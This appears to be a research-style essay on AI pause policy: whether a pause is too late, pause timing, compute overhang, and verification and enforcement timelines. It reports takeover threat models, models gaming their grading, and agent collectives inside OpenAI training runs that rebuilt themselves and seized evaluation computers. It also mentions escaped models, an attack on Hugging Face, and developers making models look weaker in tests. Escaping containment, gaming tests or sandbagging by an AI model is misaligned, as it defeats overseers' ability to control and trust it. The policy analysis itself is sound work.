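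*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a leading company might pause alone at limited risk. It would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Irving also considers it much easier for a company to choose a definition of "pause" that suits the way it works than to agree on one with competitors. A unilateral pause would not bind Musk, but it would give governments a working example to turn into law.

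The claim that no government can act in time also depends on when the decisive moment will come, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. If that is the decisive moment, a halt starting at the end of 2028 would probably be too late on Kokotajlo's forecast but would have about an 80% chance of being in time on Erdil's. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world, but could not rule it out within nine months.

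Governments can also move faster than the political claim suggests when they want something modest. Narayanan says the White House took six or seven months in 2026 to set up a voluntary process for clearing new models, and that clearing each model takes about 30 days. A halt with treaties and inspections would take longer, but claiming that no government could manage it in time requires near certainty that superintelligence will arrive early, and even Kokotajlo, who expects it in 2027, isn't that certain.

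### When a late halt helps

A halt can come too late to prevent everything and still be worth having. Let *L* be the risk of catastrophe that is already locked in, *A* the risk that a halt would avoid, and *N* any new risk that it would create. If these are separate ways for a catastrophe to happen, the total is *L + A* without a halt and *L + N* with one. A halt therefore lowers the risk whenever *A* is greater than *N*. "Too late to prevent everything" means only that *L* is greater than zero, and *L* makes no difference to the comparison. (A halt also has to lower the risk by enough to justify its other costs, such as delayed medical treatments.)

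All the figures in the following cases are invented.

A halt is worthless if *A* and *N* are both zero. Suppose a developer has published a model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and 10,000 people have downloaded it. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63% a year. Stopping new training would leave all 10,000 copies in use. Governments would do better to guard DNA suppliers and stockpile vaccines. But if stronger models would add new dangers, *A* is not zero and a halt is worthwhile.

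A halt is still useful if it is too late to prevent some of the danger but not most of it. Suppose the models already published create a 10% risk of catastrophe over three years, and continued development would add another 30 percentage points. A halt would leave the 10% in place, but further development would add only 5 points, from developers who carry on in secret, so the total would fall from 40% to 15%. Rejecting the halt because it is too late to prevent the 10% would mean giving up that 25-point reduction.

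A late halt can do harm in the situation that Christiano fears. Suppose a company close to building superintelligence has a 30% chance of losing control if it continues. If it halts but has poor security, there is a 60% chance that an adversary steals the model and continues with less care. The adversary would then have a 60% chance of losing control. The halt therefore raises the risk from 30% to 36%, assuming that the company would have stayed ahead of any thief by continuing. If better security cut the chance of theft to 20%, the halt would instead lower the risk to 12%.

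In that case a halt is harmful whenever the chance of theft is above 50%, so a company that expects to need a halt should improve its security first. Irving's condition about resuming gives some protection against rivals that don't halt too, but it would not help much against a rival that had already stolen the model. Lifland applies a similar condition to the whole United States. If talks with China failed and Chinese leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

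### Christiano's warning

Christiano's lectures in Toronto in November might seem to support the view that it is too late. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first at length. In it, he warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and even a president would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

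He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He was also alarmed by how fast AI was improving. According to Constantin, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

But a forecast of a takeover within three years implies that it hasn't happened yet, and Christiano said that much of the risk lay further out. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The figure of 50% over three years assumes the fastest possible development, and for that case he put the first year's risk at "significantly more" than 10%. If it were 20%, 30 of the 50 percentage points would still fall after the first year, so a government that took a year to impose a halt could avoid up to three-fifths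 of the risk, if the halt worked.

Christiano, however, said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments sharply slowed AI development, and he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Poor security could also make a halt fail when it was most needed. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check them in advance. But he thinks the danger is very near and still wants developers to stop part of their work now, so he clearly doesn't think it is too late.

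### How advocates of a pause answer

In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asks the people building frontier AI to "just walk away" from it before a model takes control irretrievably (Ralston, 2026). His appeal partly avoids the political claim, because researchers can resign without waiting for a government. Whether it would work depends on how many resign, because a company could easily replace one researcher but not most of its key staff at once.

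Ralston accepts that stopping might cause short-term economic pain, but replies that people have only begun to benefit from today's models, and that developers could keep building specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a good answer to the claim that the economy can't survive a pause, though it doesn't address investors who paid for much faster growth. On China, he argues that coming first in a race to the edge of a cliff has little value, and that China has at least as much reason as the United States to want a verifiable pause.

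Other advocates of an immediate stop accept much of the "too late" case. They agree that every month brings more chips, richer companies and an economy that depends more heavily on AI, but conclude that people should start now because stopping will only get harder, and governments would need time to reach an agreement. The argument works as long as stopping is still possible. Someone who thinks, as Narayanan does, that it became impossible in early 2026 would first need to be shown that it is still possible.

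### How anyone would know

A failed attempt to shut down an AI would be the clearest sign that the technical claim had come true. OpenAI's experience in 2026 was a partial warning. The Cognitive Revolution summarises an essay in which Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "agent civilizations" that formed inside OpenAI's training runs over three months. The second and third each rebuilt itself from traces left by the one before, and the third took over some of the computers OpenAI used for evaluations. OpenAI could still halt its training, so it had not lost control for good.

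An AI that nobody could shut down might still be unable to take over. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects rogue agents to become a lasting nuisance, like computer viruses, because software in a data centre can't physically overpower people. He said he would have to reconsider if there were millions of robot workers. So the evidence would have to show that an AI was beyond its developer's control and able to do irreparable harm. For models that anyone can download, an equivalent sign would be a test in which one gave an amateur the means to kill millions.

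The economic claim would gain support if a government tried a narrow pause and had to abandon it because the economy collapsed, but no government has tried one. The political claim is harder to test, because the best evidence for it would be superintelligence arriving while governments were still negotiating.

The moment to pause could also pass unnoticed. Labenz warned that if AI systems gained enough control over production, people could lose "much earlier than you know you even lost". Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment methods are good enough to detect when things start to go wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as calling it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

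A government may therefore have to decide without knowing whether it is too late. It might think there is a 60% chance that the moment to pause has passed and a 40% chance that it has not. If a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points when it came in time, and do nothing otherwise, it would cut the risk by 10 points on average. But if a halt that came too late would add 20 points of risk, halting would raise the risk by 2 points on average. The government would then need to reduce that added risk, for example by protecting model weights from theft, before it could expect a halt to help.

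## Whether to pause now or nearer the danger

Many people who expect dangerous AI within a few years want a pause eventually but think it is too early for one now. They believe the world could pause only once, or only for a few months, so they would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous. Others with the same forecast want to pause as soon as possible because they doubt that anyone could pick the right moment.

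The blogger Scott Alexander set out the options in 2023, after the Centre for Effective Altruism's Ben West had hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. Alexander sorted their views into five types:

- **Simple pause:** developers stop for a fixed time, such as six months, starting now.
- **Surgical pause:** developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.
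- **Regulatory pause:** developers stop until governments have an agency that can check new models.
- **Total stop:** nobody builds more powerful AI at all, because it might fool the regulators or be too dangerous even to test.
- **No pause:** development continues at its current speed.

Nobody in the debate defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the 2023 letter asking for one. Most thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

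The surgical pause is the clearest version of the case for waiting. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years and still finish first. Researchers would spend that time on the most advanced models available. Alexander admitted that people might not know when dangerous AI was close or how big the lead was, and that supporters could only suggest caution about both.

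### "Pause to do what?"

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same day, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Patel replied that pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, as Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported. He thought a pause might become important, but wanted a clear account of its purpose.

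Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. So people with short timelines can still disagree about whether to pause now.

Supporters of an early pause have answers to his question. Paul Christiano would pause improvements to training algorithms until companies could protect the algorithms from theft. Lifland wants to gain time for safety research and for negotiations with China. Patel's preferred pause also has a clear purpose, but it would be hard to time. A model that can align its successor can probably help build one, so the pause would have to begin after the model became useful for safety research and before anyone used it to start the explosion.

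### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then stopping

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument for a late pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure disease and ageing.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

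(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so it is more useful to compare launching it now with launching it later. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20%, launching now gives each person an 80% chance of a very long life. A year's delay reduces that chance by 2.5% of its value, or two percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about two points.

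Bostrom expects safety research to pass that test most easily once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it does, they can test the real system in a closed environment and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall" and assumes that progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then gradually slow down.

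In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that stage. Sometimes the best plan also includes speeding up beforehand, so that the windfall comes sooner. In one case, AGI would normally take five years, but the best plan is to reach it faster and launch it after 1.3 years, including any pause.

This conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and he notes that very long delays could be justified if future generations counted too. A year's delay would do those generations very little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom presents his analysis as one perspective among several and says it does not imply a particular policy.

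The windfall is also an assumption. Researchers would plausibly learn more from the real system, but nobody has measured how much more. Bostrom's main model also puts the danger from AI at launch. But a company that kept AGI in its laboratory for a year would have to contain it, and OpenAI twice failed to contain its own models in 2026.

Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, rejects the whole approach and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and doubts whether he will reach 65 before AI kills him, so he is worried about people alive today as well as future generations.

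### How an overhang builds up

Waiting would also leave less time for an overhang to build up. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, explained the problem in an essay for the debate that Alexander summarised. Her argument has five steps:

1. AI's abilities depend on hardware as well as on training methods.
2. Most proposals for a pause would stop large training runs but not the development of better chips, which have many other uses and are harder to restrict.
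3. The computing power that a given amount of money buys would therefore keep growing. It doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years.
4. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this extra power at once.
5. AI would then improve in a sudden jump, and researchers would have no chance to study the systems in between.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. When progress is gradual, each model is only slightly stronger than the last, so researchers can use well-tested models to help check the next one. After a big jump, they might have only one chance to get it right.

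Governments could lift the pause gradually, but Belrose thinks this would solve only part of the problem. The computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

### A one-year cap, worked through

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold every year, and governments cap it at today's level for one year. If today's largest run uses 1 unit, the largest run without the cap would use 4 units after one year and 16 after two.

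If companies keep adding chips at the usual rate during the cap, they can train with 4 units as soon as it ends. The largest run then jumps fourfold, to the size it would have reached without the cap, so models that need 4 units or more aren't delayed. But a model that needs 2 units, which would have been possible after six months, has to wait until month twelve.

If governments cap chip stocks as well, companies still have only 1 unit when the year ends. Their stocks then grow at the usual rate and reach 4 units after two years instead of one. There is no jump, and every later model arrives 12 months late.

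In the cases in between, if available compute grows *g*-fold during the year, the jump is also *g*-fold and the net delay is 12 × (1 − log₄ *g*) months.

| During the capped year | Jump when the cap ends | Net delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks grow fourfold, as usual | 4-fold | None |
| Chip stocks only double | 2-fold | 6 months |
| Companies spend no more than before, but chips improve at Belrose's rate | 1.3-fold | About 10 months |
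| Governments cap chip stocks too | None | 12 months |

Better chips alone cause only a small overhang in a single year. Most of the overhang comes from companies buying more chips, so its size depends on whether they keep building data centres during the pause. They would probably keep building during a short pause, given how much they have already committed to spend, especially if they could use the chips to serve customers.

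If a pause instead frightened investors away, as wolajacy expects, growth would come only from better hardware. Either fear could be justified, but they can't both come fully true, because companies that stop buying chips won't have many unused ones when the pause ends.

Better algorithms would shorten the delay even if governments capped chip stocks. Suppose algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. Without the cap, compute would also grow fourfold, making training 12 times more effective each year (4 × 3). A one-year cap would stop only the growth in compute, so the net delay would be just under seven months. Stopping research into algorithms as well would restore the full 12 months.

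So a one-year pause that doesn't limit chips can do little to delay the strongest models, but the jump at the end is only as big as a normal year's growth. Belrose's argument is strongest against long pauses with no limits on hardware. Even a fourfold jump would be worrying if it took AI from just below the dangerous level to well above it, which is more likely after a late pause than an early one. A surgical pause therefore needs limits on chips at least as much as an immediate pause does.

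### The case for stopping as soon as possible

In 2026 the researcher Katja Grace questioned the idea that the world has a limited amount of "pausing credit" to use. She thinks pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because governments would have built the machinery to do it and people who now think a halt is impossible would have seen one happen. She also argued that a pause can't begin the moment someone decides it is necessary, and that AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.

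Grace's critics argued that the world had practised lockdowns during COVID-19, but many people came to resent them and might resist them next time. Supporters of a pause replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while few people would notice if a company stopped training its next model. The limited evidence from AI companies supports Grace, since OpenAI's pause in August 2026 didn't stop it from pausing again in September. However, those pauses were short, and a long one that seemed to achieve nothing could easily make people less willing to try again.

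The idea of limited credit makes more sense for a unilateral pause than for a coordinated one. A country seven months ahead of its nearest rival can use up that lead only once. In a coordinated pause nobody has to give up a lead, so the main limits are political will and how long the parties keep to the agreement.

Grace also wrote, in a later post, that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. Bostrom wouldn't call the stakes of regulating too much tiny, because people who might have been saved would die during the delay. But extinction would kill everyone, including the many people alive today who would survive a delay of a few years.

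Michael Dickens (2026) adds reasons to think that pausing would become harder later in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. He uses "human level" to mean AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be worth a lot of money, so companies would lobby much harder against a pause.

AI that could speed up safety research would also speed up work on making AI more capable, probably by more. AI tends to be best at tasks with results that are easy to measure, and capability gains are usually easier to measure than safety gains. If one person with a good model could do the work of a whole research team, governments would find secret projects much harder to catch.

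Dickens doubts that a leading company would stop at the last minute even if it had planned to. Continuing might kill everyone, but stopping would certainly lose the company profits, and a competitor might build the dangerous system anyway. He thinks this pressure would distort its leaders' judgement of the risk. AI that could replace most workers might also change society so much that a plan made beforehand would no longer work.

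Dickens says stopping might get easier if AI takes people's jobs. The public already dislikes AI and would then dislike it much more, which might create enough political will to overcome the companies' opposition. He hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it. A government could also face opposing pressures, with voters demanding a halt while a growing share of its tax revenue came from AI.

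### Would anyone recognise the right moment?

A late pause requires somebody to notice that AI is about to become dangerous. In one version of his model, Bostrom includes safety tests and assumes that a system's chance of failing each one equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would then pass three tests in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³), and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time (0.9³). Such tests would usually expose a very dangerous system, but passing them would not show whether a system's risk was 20% or 10%.

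People could also disagree about what to test for. AI can be far better than people at mathematics and much worse at running a business, so it may become dangerous before it reaches human level at most jobs. A company that badly wanted to continue could choose whichever definition allowed it to.

Alexander suggested being cautious about the threshold, which means stopping earlier. The draft treaty sets its limits well below the suspected danger out of the same caution. A sensible surgical pause therefore comes closer to an immediate one when people are less certain where the danger begins.

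Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), describes a way to avoid choosing a single moment to pause. Developers would stop until it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, take that step, and stop again before the risk became significant. He thought it plausible that this would take decades. Researchers would still get stronger models to study, but somebody would have to judge the risk at every step, and all developers would have to wait.

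### How short timelines change the choice

Short timelines reduce the difference between pausing now and pausing later. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he is right, a pause timed just before that point would start within about a year, and people would have to begin preparing for it now. Dickens notes that a pause "as soon as possible" might not start until AI reaches human level anyway, because winning political support takes time.

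Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who took the other side in that conversation, thinks it is too early to pause. His median date for full automation is 2040. Waiting makes much more sense on that forecast, because researchers would have many years to study better models before stopping. Patel advertised the conversation with a political argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

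Short timelines also make waiting riskier. Suppose the decisive moment is equally likely to come at any time in the next *N* years, and a pause is worthless after it. Waiting one year carries a 1/*N* chance of pausing too late. If *N* is ten, that chance is 10%, and waiting is worthwhile if a pause next year would be at least 11% more valuable than one now. If *N* is two, the chance is 50%, so next year's pause would have to be at least twice as valuable.

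Waiting to pause might be better on a two-year timeline, because next year's models would be much closer to the dangerous ones and could be far more useful to study. But this argument for waiting gets weaker as AI improves. Anyone who shares Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying should be more willing to support a pause now, unless they expect the next generation to be much more useful.

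Each new model will probably be better for safety research than the last, right up to the one that is too dangerous to build, so there will always seem to be a good reason to wait before pausing. Someone who wants to wait therefore needs to decide in advance what would make them stop waiting.

### What a pause would encourage developers to do

Some people worry that a pause would reward developers who cheat. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) is by a supporter of a pause who became warier of the idea after talking with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra thought developers would have an enormous incentive to cheat, because AI is useful even when it is kept secret. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which deters other countries only if they know about it, a secret AI could earn money or help with research.

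Antra also thought that most independent researchers leave the frontier to the big companies because they expect those companies to get there first. If the companies had to stop, others might find it profitable to look for better methods. Owners of AI chips might hide them or sell them on the black market. Antra doubted that anyone could regulate training for more than three or four years without widespread cheating.

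Belrose expected honest developers to respond badly too, perhaps by looking for loopholes, such as designing models that fell just under a size limit but used their parameters more efficiently. Safety researchers might have to ask officials for permission to run experiments, which would slow the research that the pause was supposed to help.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but some of them also count against waiting. If companies know they will have to stop when their models reach a certain level, they have an incentive to get as far as they can beforehand, or to make their models look weaker in tests.

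Antra went too far in arguing that a pause would fail if even one of these problems proved real. A secret project with a few thousand chips would be slower than an open one with a million, so a pause that some projects evaded could still gain some time. If antra is right that regulation could hold for three or four years, that is longer than most of the pauses Bostrom recommends, though much shorter than the many years Lifland wants.

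### What would settle the dispute

The most useful thing to know is how much safety research depends on stronger models. If researchers could make nearly as much progress with today's models as with next year's, there would be little reason to delay the pause. If they needed models that don't exist yet, a pause now would produce much less safety research, and a long one might stop their progress.

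Belrose thought the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 showed what happens when researchers have no powerful models to study. They relied on theory and small experiments, and she thought much of their work was useless or misleading. But researchers in a pause today would still have models far more capable than GPT-3 to study. In 2023, Karnofsky already thought people could learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models.

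Christiano's view gives more support to waiting. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading and fixes for models that game their tests to help with only the next few generations. He doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. If only much stronger AI can solve the problem, an early pause can't solve it alone, though it could still give companies time to improve their security.

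If safety research needs many years even with AI's help, as Lifland thinks, a short surgical pause, however well timed, would end before researchers had finished.

AI companies could test some of this now by giving similar teams the same safety problems, one with the newest model and another with a model from a year earlier, and comparing their progress. They could also check how many of the safety methods that worked on last year's models still work on this year's. If most do, stopping early would be easier to justify. If most fail, researchers would have a reason to want newer models, but also to doubt that methods developed just before the dangerous level would work beyond it.

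A second comparison would test Dickens's claim that AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If the gap between the two speedups grew with each new model, waiting to pause would make safety research faster but leave it further behind capabilities research.

Better research would not settle every disagreement. In 2023 Belrose put the risk of extinction from failed alignment at only 1% or 2%, and at that level even a very productive pause could remove little risk. She feared AI less than the global tyranny that might be needed to enforce a pause. David Manheim, who argued with her at length, thought they disagreed mostly about predictions rather than values. He found this encouraging because evidence could eventually change people's minds. If timelines are short, though, people might have to decide whether to pause before that evidence is available.

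## Whether enforcement could be built in time

A government that decided today to pause AI could not enforce the pause immediately, because it would need the legal power to stop a training run and knowledge of where such runs could happen. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes Amodei as calling it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which America and its rivals both slow down. But "very hard" could mean that such an agreement would take one year or ten, and on short timelines that difference determines whether a pause is possible.

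Two studies from July 2025 give the most useful estimates. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could split a training run across many small sites with little loss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared six ways of checking compliance and found that methods relying on people need little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round hardware-based methods until much more research is done.

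Enforcement has several parts, and some would be ready long before others:

| Part | What could work within months | What would take years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An order to report large chip clusters | A new law or a ratified treaty | US order of 2023; past treaties |
| Register of large clusters | Clusters of more than 100 H100 chips, by day 100 of a treaty | Clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, by year two | Scher and colleagues |
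| Data-centre inspections | Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers; perhaps simple monitoring devices | Devices that a hostile state cannot fool | Baker and colleagues; Harack and colleagues |
| Monitoring of chip supply | Sales records and checks at a few factories | Control of production if it spreads to more countries | No study gives a date |
| Verification built into chips | Security features that some chips already have | New features, several years | Harack and colleagues |
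| Detection of secret sites | Satellite images and power records, for very large sites | Reliable detection of small sites | No study gives a date |

### Legal authority and the register

A government can demand information quickly. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report large training runs and the location of their biggest clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a reporting requirement based only on an executive order may not outlast a change of president. A government would probably need a new law to gain the power to stop a training run. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the first draft to entry into force.

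The United States and China are the two governments that matter most, and according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither has an institution that combines skill in testing models with authority over national security and diplomacy. Nobody seems to have estimated how long it would take to create one.

The register has the clearest timetable. The draft treaty gives owners 120 days to declare their clusters, and an appendix sets deadlines for the authorities according to cluster size. The deadlines make sense when compared with the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit for a training run:

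| Cluster size, in H100s | Deadline for registration | Time needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

If everything went to plan, the authorities would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first finish a forbidden run. The largest clusters could finish one much sooner, but they are also the easiest to find.

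These deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues assume that by then the authorities will have located the clusters of more than 1,000 H100s and trained their inspectors. Their staged plan starts with joint declarations and research on verification, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of big training runs. After that, the two countries negotiate limits and test the inspection methods. None of the stages has a date. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. That agreement resembles the plan's early stages but is far from letting inspectors into data centres.

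### Inspectors, devices and chips

An inspector can easily recognise a large data centre by its server racks and cooling equipment, but will find it much harder to tell what the chips are computing. Interviews and whistleblowers can help, but Baker and colleagues point out that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

Monitoring devices could give better evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that could be added to existing data centres using ordinary parts. Devices on the network cables would record a short fingerprint of all the data passing between chips. The owner could not later substitute different data without changing the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the data itself. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have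 to produce the matching data in a sealed room, where other computers would check it.

Inspectors can deter cheating by checking a random sample of jobs. Suppose they check 1% of all jobs and always recognise a forbidden one. A cheater who needs 500 forbidden jobs then has a 0.7% chance of escaping notice (0.99⁵⁰⁰). In practice, a mismatch might come from a faulty chip, and a cheater could claim that it did. Both sides would have to learn through testing what ordinary faults look like, and agree on how to investigate suspicious ones. The testing would take time even if the devices were ready.

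The draft aims for installation in weeks or months, which nobody has yet achieved. Harack and colleagues thought that devices outside the chips might need as little as several months of focused work. Progress so far is small in scale. The hardware firm amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results. These experiments are useful, but a rack is tiny compared with a hostile government's data centre of 100,000 chips.

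*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the possible methods again in November and concluded that they vary in maturity and need further research and testing. The verdict in July 2025 was much the same. If the five years of serious effort had begun then, they would end in mid-2030, but a few pilots hardly count as serious effort by governments.

Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined examined one another's code and ran it on private data. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from American or Chinese hackers.

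New verification features would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. Rival governments would also have to trust those features, but nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

### Chip supply and hidden sites

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty (not the Matthew Barnett who warned of a permanent ban), thinks it is much easier to track new chips from the factory than to find those already sold. A government could start with manufacturers' sales records, but tracking new chips would not help it find those that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

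Somebody with 100,000 smuggled chips in one building could reach the treaty's limit in under three hours. A training run 1,000 times larger, which is closer to what the frontier requires, would take about four months. Satellites can detect the heat and transmission lines of a building that size. Scher and colleagues would even inspect aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

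Satellites would be much less useful if the owner split the chips into 6,667 groups of 15, each too small to need registration. The groups would have to train one model together over ordinary networks, which is still less efficient than using a single site, though companies continue to publish research on improving this kind of training. So governments could probably detect a huge secret data centre within months, but nobody can promise a date by which they could detect thousands of tiny ones.

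### Privacy takes time

The five-year estimate assumes that countries want to protect their secrets and keep using their chips. A government willing to give up some secrecy or some chip use could move faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection, could often replace them.

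Peter Barnett mentions a last resort that needs no new technology. Countries would switch off or unplug their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be enormously disruptive, because people would also lose the models they already use. But because the option exists, the enforcement lead time (*E* in the first section) depends partly on how frightened governments are.

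Inspectors could use crude checks like this while engineers developed better devices. They would not help with hidden chips, since nobody can confirm that an undeclared chip is unplugged.

### How long earlier controls took

History gives lead times from two years to about 15:

| Precedent | Proposal | Working control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years |
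| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the United Nations, 1958 | In force, March 1970 | 11 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | In force, April 1997 | 13 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Scientists' warning, 1974 | In force, January 1989 | 15 years |

The biologists' moratorium is the most encouraging precedent, because researchers stopped the riskiest experiments almost as soon as the letter appeared. But the field was small and relied on public money, and no company had invested billions of dollars in them. The 1976 guidelines bound only researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. An AI pause would have to bind rich private companies and rival states.

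The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspectors into nuclear plants around the world, but it let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI treaty would have to restrain those furthest ahead, which is harder. Nuclear inspectors also look for scarce, radioactive materials, whereas anyone can copy an AI model without leaving a trace. Even with that advantage, nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

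The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles a possible AI treaty in one way, because its inspectors visit private factories that make chemicals with ordinary uses. But its members were giving up weapons of declining military value, while governments expect AI to become more valuable. The convention also shows that a ban can take a long time to carry out, since its members did not finish destroying their declared stockpiles until 2023.

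The Montreal Protocol took much less time once governments wanted it. Formal talks began in December 1986, and the agreement was in force 25 months later. But manufacturers were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, and nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence. Violations of the protocol can also be detected in the atmosphere, while secret AI training can't be. In 2018 scientists measured unexpected emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

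All these delays include years when governments were not convinced or could not agree, so they don't show how long it takes to set up inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in December 1987. Inspectors were visiting missile bases by July 1988. They were counting large objects, which is easier than checking computations, but the example suggests that reaching political agreement can take far longer than starting inspections.

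### The chance that enforcement comes first

How much these lead times matter depends on when dangerous AI arrives. As an illustration, suppose it has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of *M* years from now. The chance that it has not arrived after *E* years is then 2^(−*E*/*M*):

| Enforcement lead time | Median arrival in 3 years | Median arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 93% |
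| 2 years | 63% | 87% |
| 5 years | 31% | 71% |
| 10 years | 10% | 50% |

If the median timeline to advanced AI is three years, a register and inspectors that took one year to set up would have about an 80% chance of being ready before the AI arrives. The full system that Harack and colleagues describe would have less than a one-in-three chance, and a treaty as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would have a 5% chance.

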